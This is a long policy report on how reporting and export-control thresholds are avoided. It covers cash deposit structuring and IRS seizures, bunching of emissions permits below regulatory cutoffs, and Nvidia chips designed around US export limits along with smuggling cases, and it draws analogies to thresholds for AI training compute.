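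The IRS's figures for 2025, which include suspicious activity reports, show a similar pattern. Almost 89% of its criminal division's investigations had filings on the main suspect, but only 11.7% had begun with one, although Guy Ficco, the division's head, calls the filings "often the first signal that something isn't right". The filings help a great deal once investigators have a suspect.

Nobody knows how many of the half-million structuring reports concern criminal money. About 13% of the agencies GAO surveyed track their use of cash reports, and two described tracking outcomes such as convictions. The best evidence comes from an episode in which the IRS acted on the structuring flag with very little other information.

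### Seizures based on the pattern alone

Under civil forfeiture, the US government can take property linked to an offence without charging anyone. In a structuring case, that property is the deposited money. From 2012 to 2014, IRS investigators had a policy of seizing structured deposits even when the money was lawfully obtained, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading*.

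A run of deposits just under $10,000 was enough to get a warrant, so an agent could build such a case from bank records. In 2013 agents took about $940,000 from Andrew Clyde, a Georgia gun dealer who later became a congressman. He explained that his insurance covered no more than $10,000 of cash outside the shop, so he never carried more than that to the bank. He gave up $50,000 to get the rest back. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, lost nearly $33,000. She had kept her deposits small because her mother told her it saved the bank paperwork. The government later dropped her case.

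If Clyde's explanation was true, he wasn't structuring, because he wasn't trying to avoid the report. Hinders is a harder case because she did mean to stay under the reporting threshold, which is close to what the statute forbids, but had nothing to hide. Their bank records would have looked much alike, and a careful drug dealer's could have looked the same.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* in 2017. The report covers a sample of 278 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2015. In 231 of them, or 83%, the money came from a lawful source and the auditors found no tax violation. In another 21, the money was lawful but the owner had broken tax law. The other 26, or 9.4%, involved illegal activity or illegal money. According to Techdirt's *Investigation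 Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*, 210 of the 252 owners with lawful money ran businesses that deal in cash.

The government kept $17.3 million, about $75,000 each, from the 231 people who had done nothing wrong except perhaps split their deposits. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) compares this with the $130.6 million that the IRS took by civil forfeiture in 649 investigations over the same period, an average of about $200,000. If the sample was typical of all 649, around $40 million, a little under a third of the money, came from people like these.

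The 9.4% comes from cases that agents chose, so it doesn't measure how many people with structured-looking deposits are criminals. When agents found drug money, they may have brought a money-laundering case instead, which could have kept the drug cases out of the sample. Even taken at face value, 9.4% may be well above the rate among ordinary business customers. If so, the pattern was a decent reason to check someone's tax returns or call them. Investigators instead used it as a reason to seize the money in people's accounts, and TIGTA found that they usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. It also found that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", seizures that agents could make fast and settle by negotiation, when tracing the money to a crime would have taken much longer.

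Richard Weber, then head of the IRS investigators, replied that his division had never violated the structuring laws, because the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires the reports, doesn't distinguish lawful money from unlawful. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes his letter. He was right about the act. Since October 2014, before the audit came out, his division had also pursued lawful money only in exceptional circumstances and with a senior executive's approval. But a later chief could reverse this internal policy, and the auditors found several lapses after it took effect.

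Congress put a firmer limit into law in 2019 with the Taxpayer First Act. The act included the RESPECT Act, a bill that had been reintroduced within days of TIGTA's report (Money Laundering News, 2017). The IRS may now seize structured money only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide some other crime. Owners can also get a prompt court hearing. Splitting lawful money to avoid a report is still a crime.

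### Being near the threshold isn't enough

Banks still had good reason to report almost anything that looked like structuring. Missing a suspicious deposit could get them in trouble with their regulator, while reporting an innocent one took only staff time. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators tried to correct this. Under their guidance, a deposit or series of deposits at or near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also have some reason to believe that the customer was trying to evade the cash report. If it decides not to file, it doesn't have to write down why.

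The guidance doesn't change the law, and banks can keep their automated monitoring. In the announcement by FinCEN (2025), Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said the wider aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity". It is too early to tell whether banks will file fewer reports, and a cautious compliance officer might reasonably keep filing as before.

The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, and inflation has made it steadily less useful. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 had the purchasing power of about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of cash reports in each year since 2014. As prices rise, more honest businesses make deposits near the threshold, so a $9,500 deposit becomes weaker evidence of evasion.

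Even a modest increase in the threshold would eliminate many reports, because 65% of the cash reports filed in 2023 were for $20,000 or less. Most law enforcement agencies oppose an increase, and an estimated 76% told GAO that it would hurt their ability to fight crime. Bankers want a higher threshold. A bill to raise it to $30,000, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1799* (2026), passed the House Financial Services Committee by 30 votes to 24 in January, according to the bankers' association ICBA (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods describes a Senate bill with the same figure.

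The Treasury could change the thresholds without Congress. In July, Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had told lawmakers that the agency's leaders were discussing the thresholds, although they had left any change out of a related rule proposal. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering increases that would depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Such increases would probably spare many established restaurants, since a bank with twenty years of a customer's deposits already knows what a normal week looks like.

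### Lowering the threshold in one place

FinCEN can also order businesses in a particular area to report transactions that businesses elsewhere don't have to report. Section 5324 covers these geographic targeting orders as well as the $10,000 rule, so splitting a payment to avoid a report under one is also structuring. The orders provide a rough test of how people respond when a reporting threshold suddenly appears or drops.

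The best-studied geographic targeting orders concern property. From 2016 FinCEN required title insurers, which check and insure ownership in nearly every American home sale, to name the people behind companies that bought expensive houses without a mortgage. The first orders covered purchases above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami-Dade County. In 2017 FinCEN reported that about 30% of the purchases disclosed under the orders involved someone who was already the subject of a suspicious activity report. In 2018 it lowered the threshold to $300,000 and applied it in twelve metropolitan areas. The orders did identify people of interest to investigators, but the 30% figure doesn't show how many buyers took steps to avoid being reported.

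Economists disagree about whether the orders changed buyers' behaviour. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated that mortgage-free purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders began, which would mean that most such buyers cared enough about anonymity to avoid reporting. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later found no clear effect on the number or price of these purchases. If they are right, buyers either didn't mind reporting or didn't expect anyone to check what they reported.

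Until August 2017 the orders didn't cover purchases paid for by wire transfer, so a buyer could stay out of the reports by paying that way. Such a purchase would still appear in property records as a company buying without a mortgage. The loophole therefore can't account for the 70% fall, but it could help explain why Collin and his colleagues found nothing. It also shows how easily people can get around a narrow rule without any change showing in the researchers' data.

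The more recent orders concern cash on the south-west border. In March 2025 FinCEN told money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Some of the businesses sued, and federal judges in both states blocked the order for the plaintiffs. FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 when it renewed the order that September. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a further order in September 2026, requiring certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000.

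Choosing these businesses makes some sense, since in 2023 agencies accessed nearly 10% of the cash reports that money services businesses had filed over the previous five years, against less than 3% of those from banks. But those reports covered sums above $10,000, and there is little reason to expect the same rate for reports on people sending $1,200 to their families. A customer can also avoid a local order by driving to a town it doesn't cover, and no published study seems to have measured how many did. So far, the border orders provide more evidence about cost and legal resistance than about evasion.

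FinCEN makes better use of small transactions by combining them with other signs. In an August 2026 analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, about 97% of which came from money services businesses, recurring descriptions included suspected structuring, payments outside a customer's usual pattern, and money sent to places along common migration routes. Although a single $900 transfer is unremarkable, a series of them to strangers in towns along a migration route stands out.

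### What made the signal usable

The cash system can detect splitting because someone besides the customer sees the money. A bank knows the date, branch and amount of each deposit and what the customer usually does, and it can face serious penalties for not reporting. Sometimes it sees the customer decide to split. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers, when asked for the details the form requires, cancel the transaction or break it into smaller ones. This behavior gives a bank far more information than the amount alone, but it doesn't prove a crime, since some of these people only dislike giving out personal information.

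The arrangement depends on the third party being honest and attentive. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures that let one money launderer move more than $470 million through the bank, with help from employees to whom he gave gift cards. Even an honest bank sees only its own customers. FinCEN receives filings from about 324,000 institutions and other filers, so it can connect three banks' suspicions about the same person, but only if each bank became suspicious. Cloud companies might play the banks' role for AI training, but each would also see only its own customers.

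To add up a stranger's deposits and see whether they have passed $10,000, a bank also has to know who made the small ones. One large bank told GAO that it records identities from $500 upwards, while three others don't do so below $10,000, because they read the same rule differently. One bank had combined reports naming more than 750 people, and investigators complained that such reports can lump together unrelated transactions. Agencies accessed over half of all reports naming more than 50 people in 2023, but this seems to be mainly because a longer list of names is more likely to match a search.

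The rule for adding up payments covers only one bank and one business day, so software can apply it, and the offence of splitting payments covers the rest. This arrangement seems sensible, but it requires officials to prove why someone made a deposit, which is difficult, and the seizures show what can happen when they don't. Officials benefit from how well known the $10,000 threshold is. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. It would be easy to prove that an AI developer knew the threshold, since any company that can afford 10^26 operations has lawyers who know it. Purpose would be harder to prove, because engineers have many ordinary reasons to train a model in stages.

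## Do polluters stay just below emissions reporting cutoffs?

At most factories, the owner calculates the greenhouse gas emissions, usually from fuel records and standard formulas, and then decides whether the total is high enough to report. Nobody from outside measures the gases, whereas banks count their customers' cash. An AI developer likewise calculates the figure that determines whether the law applies.

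### The 25,000-tonne threshold

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected emissions figures through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program since the 2010 reporting year, and it publishes them site by site. In the federal regulations, eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provision* requires some kinds of site to report however much they emit. Sites in other listed industries must report once they emit 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Any other site must report if its boilers, turbines and engines emit that much.

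To reach a single total, the owner multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat a tonne of that gas traps over a century with the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps:

CO2e = Σ (GHG_i × GWP_i)

GHG_i is the mass of gas i. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a site that emits 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 200 tonnes of methane totals 25,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and must report.

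The rule lets a site's owner choose among four approved methods for comparing its fuel emissions with the threshold, from multiplying the fuel burned by a standard factor to monitoring the exhaust continuously. The same site might be over the threshold at 25,300 tonnes by one method and under it at 24,800 by another.

Many small sites never calculate their emissions. According to an information sheet from EPA (2018), a site doesn't need to do so if its fuel-burning equipment has a combined capacity below 30 million British thermal units an hour, because the agency presumes that it emits less than 25,000 tonnes. The presumption is safe because, by EPA's standard factors, a boiler just under that size would emit about 24,500 tonnes if it burned ordinary coal every hour of the year, and about 14,000 if it burned gas.

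A site that has started reporting can stop only after it reports less than 25,000 tonnes a year for five years in a row, or less than 15,000 for three, and tells EPA why its emissions fell. If it reaches 25,000 again, it has to resume. A site that already reports therefore gains little from a one-off trick such as putting off December's production until January. A site that has never reported has much more reason to stay below the cutoff. If it finishes the year at 25,100 tonnes, it has to file at least six annual reports, unless its emissions later fall below 15,000 tonnes.

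The cost of reporting is modest for a large plant. EPA estimates that it costs about 8,200 reporters a total of $303 million a year, or roughly $37,000 each on average. In 2022 Congress created a charge on excess methane from oil and gas sites that report more than 25,000 tonnes, which seemed likely to make the same threshold matter far more to those companies. In July 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034.

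Two months later, EPA proposed to end most of the program. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would permanently end reporting for 46 categories of sources and suspend it until 2034 for most oil and gas sites. EPA argued that it had not used most of the data for its work under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law.

EPA has not finalized the proposal, but it has twice delayed the deadline for 2025 reports. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from March to October 2026, and a later EPA notice (2026) moved it to 10 March 2027. As of December 2026, the reporting requirement is still in force, but 2024 is the last year for which sites have had to file. Many companies asked EPA to keep at least part of the program, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting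 in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. If the program ends, several states, including California, New York, Washington and Colorado, will still collect reports under their own rules.

### Is there a pile-up at 25,000 tonnes?

The federal greenhouse gas data alone can't support the usual test for bunching, because most sites below 25,000 tonnes don't report. The exceptions are sites in industries that must report at any size and sites that must keep reporting for some years before they can leave the program. Neither group is a fair sample of small emitters. EPA's *Who is eligible to discontinue complying with the GHGRP using the “offramp”?* explains that even sites in the first group may stop reporting after three years below 15,000 tonnes.

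The data could still show a gap just above the threshold, where sites that stay below it to avoid reporting would otherwise appear. Suppose a curve fitted to sites above 40,000 tonnes predicts 500 sites between 25,000 and 30,000, but only 420 report. The 80 missing sites might have moved below the threshold. But this estimate depends on extending the curve beyond its data, rather than filling a gap with data on both sides. If the curve predicted 450 sites, only 30 would be missing. In either case, EPA could estimate how many sites moved but couldn't identify them, because those sites didn't file.

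EPA can more easily notice a site dropping below the cutoff if the site already reports, because it can compare emissions from year to year and see a fall from 40,000 tonnes to 24,800, for example. It has no earlier reports for a new plant designed to emit 24,000 tonnes.

Power plants are easier to study below the threshold because they also report their fuel use to federal energy statisticians. Researchers can use that data to calculate emissions for plants that don't report to EPA. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) summarizes a study that did this for companies with plants on both sides of the 25,000-tonne threshold. After the program began, these companies lowered emission rates by 7% at their reporting plants but raised them at their plants below the threshold. The researchers found no reduction when they looked at each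 company as a whole.

The companies seem to have cared more about publicity than about the work of reporting. Changes were especially large at publicly traded companies, whose shareholders can read the published figures. The companies could benefit without holding any plant at 24,900 tonnes, so a search for bunching just below the cutoff would have missed them. The shift was detectable only with figures for the owners' other plants.

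California allows something closer to a bunching test, because its smaller emitters also report. Since 2013, the state's cap-and-trade system has required sites that emit 25,000 tonnes or more to hold a permit for each tonne. The system limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. At $22 a tonne, the price at the end of the period below, a site emitting 25,000 tonnes would need permits worth $550,000 a year, including any it received free. That is about fifteen times the average cost of a federal report.

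*Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) examines the state's data for 2008 to 2021. Many more firms were just below 25,000 tonnes in 2013 than in 2011, and there was a new, sharp drop in the number of firms at the threshold. A statistical test for such a drop was positive in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021. But when Oumarou kept only the firms already in the data in 2011, the clustering in 2013 disappeared, and the test was positive only in 2017 and 2021.

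Oumarou's explanation is that existing firms would find it expensive to replace their equipment, while new ones can build to stay below the threshold. That is plausible, but some of the newcomers to the data may not be new firms. If California widened its reporting requirement at about that time, existing small sites would have appeared in the records for the first time, all below the threshold, without changing their emissions. The share of firms below 25,000 tonnes rose by more than ten percentage points in 2012 alone, which is very fast for new construction. This objection undermines the comparison with 2011 more than it does the later tests, which look for a drop within one year's filings.

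The years before California's permit system give weak evidence about the effect of reporting alone. The federal threshold already applied to emissions in 2010 and 2011, but Oumarou found no drop at 25,000 tonnes in the California data from before the permits. Federal reporting may have been too small a burden to be worth avoiding. However, these sites were reporting to the state anyway, so staying below the federal threshold would have hidden little.

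The European Union's emissions trading system covers sites that burn fuel with more than 20 megawatts of heat capacity, but boilers under 3 megawatts don't count toward the total. An owner could therefore stay outside the system by buying seven boilers of 2.9 megawatts, 20.3 in all, instead of one large one. Member states may also excuse sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes and have less than 35 megawatts, as long as those sites face an equivalent measure such as a carbon tax. Excused sites must keep monitoring their emissions and rejoin if they reach 25,000 tonnes. A researcher could therefore look for bunching just below 25,000 tonnes, since national authorities have figures from both sides. The system doesn't provide the same data around 20 megawatts, because smaller sites are outside it.

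### Permits that keep a plant below the line

The best evidence of bunching among polluters comes from a threshold that regulators openly let plants stay below. The Clean Air Act sets stricter rules for a "major source" of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and soot. In most places, a plant is major if it could emit at least 100 US tons a year. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extremely bad air and can be 10 in the Los Angeles region.

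A plant is classified as a major or minor source by its potential to emit, meaning the most it could release given its design, its pollution controls and any legal limit on its operation. A boiler that emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would emit 175 tons if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, which makes it a major source. If its owner accepts a permit that limits it to 4,900 hours, its potential falls to 98 tons and it becomes a minor source. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor". The rule gives owners a reason to accept such limits, but running the boiler for 5,500 hours would breach the permit.

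Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected these permit figures for 46,348 plants in nine states, with about half the records from Illinois. They found substantial bunching below the thresholds. Their model suggests that plants whose potential emissions would otherwise be between 100 and about 124 tons prefer to shrink to avoid major status, while larger plants accept it. Plants have reason to avoid that status because major sources receive more inspections, formal actions and penalties, by about half a standard deviation on a combined index. Major sources may also have to install better controls, renew their permits more often and pay for pollution cuts elsewhere.

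These results are early, and the estimates of the regulation's cost are rougher than the finding that plants bunch. Ozaltun and colleagues also compared the permits with the states' records of actual emissions. Plants near the threshold emitted only about a fifth of their potential emissions, so a plant with a permit for 99 tons might release about 20. Some of the limits probably rule out hours the plant was never going to run. Such limits let a plant escape the stricter rules without polluting less, while a plant that cuts its hours or adds a filter to qualify does reduce pollution.

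Permits at least show why a plant falls just below the cutoff. They record its design, controls and limits, so an inspector can see that a boiler capable of emitting 175 tons has a limit that brings its permitted emissions down to 98, whereas a bank clerk has to guess why a customer deposited $9,900. The inspector can also ask for the log of running hours. Most owners of plants just below 100 tons have therefore already told the state what they are doing, and a surplus of such plants is useful for deciding whose logs to read.

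Deciding how easily a plant should be able to leave the stricter class is harder. Toxic air pollutants have their own major source thresholds of 10 tons a year for any one pollutant and 25 tons for all of them combined. From 1995 to 2018, under EPA's "once in, always in" policy, a plant that was a major source when the toxic pollutant rules first applied to it had to follow them permanently. A 2020 rule lets a plant leave at any time if it brings its actual and potential emissions below the thresholds. The Biden administration restricted this in 2024, but Congress repealed the restriction in June 2025 and EPA restored the 2020 rule in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

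Environmental groups objected that the 2020 rule could let plants increase their emissions. For example, a chemical plant whose strict controls had cut its toxic pollutants from 60 tons a year to 5 could accept a limit of 24 tons, leave the major class and run its controls less carefully. It could then lawfully emit almost five times as much as before. Supporters answer that a permanent obligation gives a plant emitting 30 tons no reason to cut to 20, which is also true. The greenhouse gas program's wait of three or five years is a compromise between these positions, though it covers only reporting, and a plant that leaves the program may emit as much as it did before.

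### How outsiders caught misleading air-quality figures

Two studies of air quality show how outsiders can detect strategic behaviour when they have enough data. Both concern local governments that had a reason to make the air look better than it was, rather than factories' reports.

From 2001 to 2010, Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less, which for particles meant at most 150 micrograms per cubic metre, counted as a "blue sky" day, and higher authorities judged cities partly on how many they had. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined how the daily figures were distributed around 100. Weather and traffic should produce about as many days at 101 or 102 as at 99 or 100. Instead, in about half of the cities, the number of days dropped suddenly just above 100 in the particle data.

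The statistical pattern was enough because the cities had to publish an index for every day, good or bad. Ghanem and Zhang then compared similar days and found that the odd figures tended to appear when a false figure would be hardest to notice. That makes a real last-minute cut in pollution a less likely explanation. Such a cut would also have had to bring a city's index to within a point or two of 100. The test can't identify which of the reported 99s were false.

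Many US particle monitors recorded the air only one day in six, on a calendar that EPA published in advance. Each reading stood for six days, so a city that kept its air clean on monitored days could look cleaner than it was. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements of particles to compare monitored and unmonitored days. In areas with these monitors, pollution was about 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days.

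A six-day pollution cycle is hard to explain innocently, because work and traffic follow a seven-day week and the weather follows neither. Zou also found that cities issued more air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on days when the monitors were running. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was widest when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Even perfectly accurate monitors could not have detected this gap, because they were off on the other days. Zou needed an instrument that recorded on those days too, and it showed only the average gap across many places.

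Governments can also switch off a pollution monitor, a tactic that *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines. If the gaps in the monitor's record fall mainly on days with a pollution alert, they are a sign of avoidance. Inspectors can detect these gaps only because they know which readings should be there. The EPA can't detect missing greenhouse gas reports in the same way because it has no list of the sites that should file them.

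Companies of any size also have reasons to misstate their emissions. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2025), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, found signs that some errors in firms' carbon disclosures are deliberate and help create favourable trends. A regulator who examined only the sites near 25,000 tonnes would miss such errors elsewhere.

### What a regulator loses when small sites file nothing

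The reporting threshold excludes only a small share of emissions. The federal program captures 85 to 90% of US emissions, according to *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Data Identifies Top Polluters* (2026), a report from EDGI, which opposes ending the program. Part of the rest is missing because Congress has barred EPA from collecting data on manure emissions from farms. In California, where smaller sites also report, firms below 25,000 tonnes made up four in ten reporting firms on average but produced only 1.12% of the emissions. The threshold is therefore in about the right place for measuring how much carbon dioxide American industry emits.

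The loss matters more for detecting avoidance. Without reports from sites below the threshold, EPA can't estimate how often a flag on sites at 24,000 tonnes would be a false alarm. Nor can it easily tell a site that has never come near the threshold from one that crossed it and didn't report. Under the rule, owners should recalculate after any change that might take them over, such as longer hours or a new boiler, but an owner who never does so sends EPA nothing to check. Sites that leave the program properly must keep their records for another three years, but sites that never entered it have no such duty.

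Reports from above a threshold can still be uninformative if the form omits the quantity that triggers reporting. American factories must file with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of chemical pollution, if they make or process enough of a listed chemical in a year. According to FindLaw, the threshold was 75,000 pounds in 1987 and 50,000 in 1988, and has been 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) since 1989. The standard form asks how much of the chemical the factory released, but not how much it made or processed, so nobody can use the forms to plot how close each factory was to the threshold, above or below it. With that data, the changes in the threshold ought to be ideal for separating avoidance from a preference for round numbers, as the changing thresholds in Colombia's contracts were.

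A short annual form for sites between, say, 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes, giving only the total and the method used to calculate it, would fill most of the gap, and an AI registry could do the same. This would create a new threshold at 10,000 tonnes, and sites below it would still not report. Sites would have less reason to avoid the new threshold, because a short form takes little work and the full duties would still begin at 25,000 tonnes. The totals would need to be checked against some outside record, though, because owners who understate their fuel could put a false total on a short form as easily as on a long one.

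## What have limits on AI chip exports revealed about circumvention?

An outsider can check a chip's speed far more easily than a factory's emissions. Manufacturers publish specifications for their customers, who can test the chips themselves. Since October 2022 the US government has used these specifications to decide which AI chips companies may send to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has rewritten the rules several times as people found ways around them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, redesigned its products to fall just outside the limits. Smugglers lied about where chips were going, and Chinese companies rented chips in other countries.

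### Chips built to the limits

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Chips use the links to exchange results, which thousands of them must do constantly while training one large model. The limits closely matched the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100. The A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

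Nvidia had to change only one of the two figures to escape the rule. A month later it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, based on the newer H100, had its links slowed from 900 to 400 but kept the same performance score, more than three times the limit. Nvidia designed both chips to the threshold, openly and legally, and they were still very good. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with software that made better use of the slower links.

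The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS had learned that chips outside the first rule were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside it. It dropped link speed and set limits on two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a standardized version of the old score, which companies had been calculating in different ways. Performance density divides TPP by the area of the chip:

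TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

Performance density = TPP / chip area in mm²

The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

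BIS added density to stop buyers from ordering more, smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,956, under the 4,800 limit, and four of them would do the work of one H100. But each piece would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. To lower the density, a manufacturer has to put less computing power on the same amount of silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

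Nvidia did that with the H20. The chip is as large as an H100 but does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The 2023 rule also has a lower band, in which sellers can ship to China without a licence if they notify BIS first. That band starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 fell just outside both parts, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notice.

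| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Rule it was designed to stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | None |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | None |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | October 2022 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | October 2023 |

A single chip just under a threshold can be strong evidence of evasion, unlike a single tax return. The H20 was only 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and there is no ordinary reason to build a chip as large as the H100 with 15% of its computing power. Nvidia's designs also changed when the rule did, like the Colombian contracts. The A800 and H800 had full performance but slower links, while the later H20 had full-speed links but much lower performance.

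The H20 was still useful because the 2023 limits did not cover memory. A trained model reads its parameters from memory each time it produces a piece of text, so memory speed often determines how fast it can answer. The H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor in these chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speeds.

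After that, the limits began to change for other reasons. That summer the Trump administration reversed its position on the H20 and agreed to license it in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS went further, replacing its presumption that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The government was now considering sales of a chip with about the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20.

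Under these licences, an independent laboratory must check the capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States, and sales of a product to China can't exceed half the number sold to American users (Federal Register, 2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

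### Chips that left on false papers

Sending China even one chip that exceeds the limits is illegal without a licence, so smugglers can't evade the rule by keeping shipments small. They lie about the contents or destination instead.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme that investigators called Operation Gatekeeper. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

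Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that Gong's associates got chips through front buyers, who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that didn't require a licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a made-up company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

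A larger case involves servers believed to come from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS announced the tighter limits. The timing could be a coincidence, but the H800 lost its exemption at about the same time, leaving buyers who wanted fast chips with fewer legal options.

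In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate relies heavily on press reports of individual deals and on assumptions about how many deals went unreported.

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites another estimate, from the Financial Times, that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The newspaper based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or about 67,000 to 133,000 a year. The annual figure falls within the range for 2024, but it is weak confirmation because it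 covers a different period and comes from similar evidence.

### What gave the smugglers away

In these cases the evidence came mostly from two records that didn't match. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the prosecutors, the pair's company had opened soon after the first controls, and the money for the shipments came from firms in Hong Kong and China instead of from the forwarders named as recipients. The payments or the shipping records alone would have looked normal, but a company that receives chips without paying for them is probably not the final customer.

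BIS included some warning signs of this kind in its 2023 rule, mostly for chip factories. One is that, before the October 2022 controls, a customer's website advertised an ability to make advanced chips. This is a clever sign to use because the company had no reason to hide the ability when it wrote the page. Another is an order from China for any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion).

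In May 2025 BIS published broader guidance for companies that sell and ship chips. It warns them about customers who never bought advanced chips before October 2022. It also tells them to check when a customer's company was founded and whether the data centre on the order has enough power and cooling to run the chips.

The signs based on dates must produce many false alarms. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and companies worldwide then began buying AI chips for the first time. A cloud company founded in Malaysia in 2023 might be a front for a Chinese buyer or an ordinary business that saw an opportunity. The buyer's power supply is a better test. A thousand H100s can draw 700 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling, so an honest buyer will have a building that can supply it, while a front company with a rented office won't.

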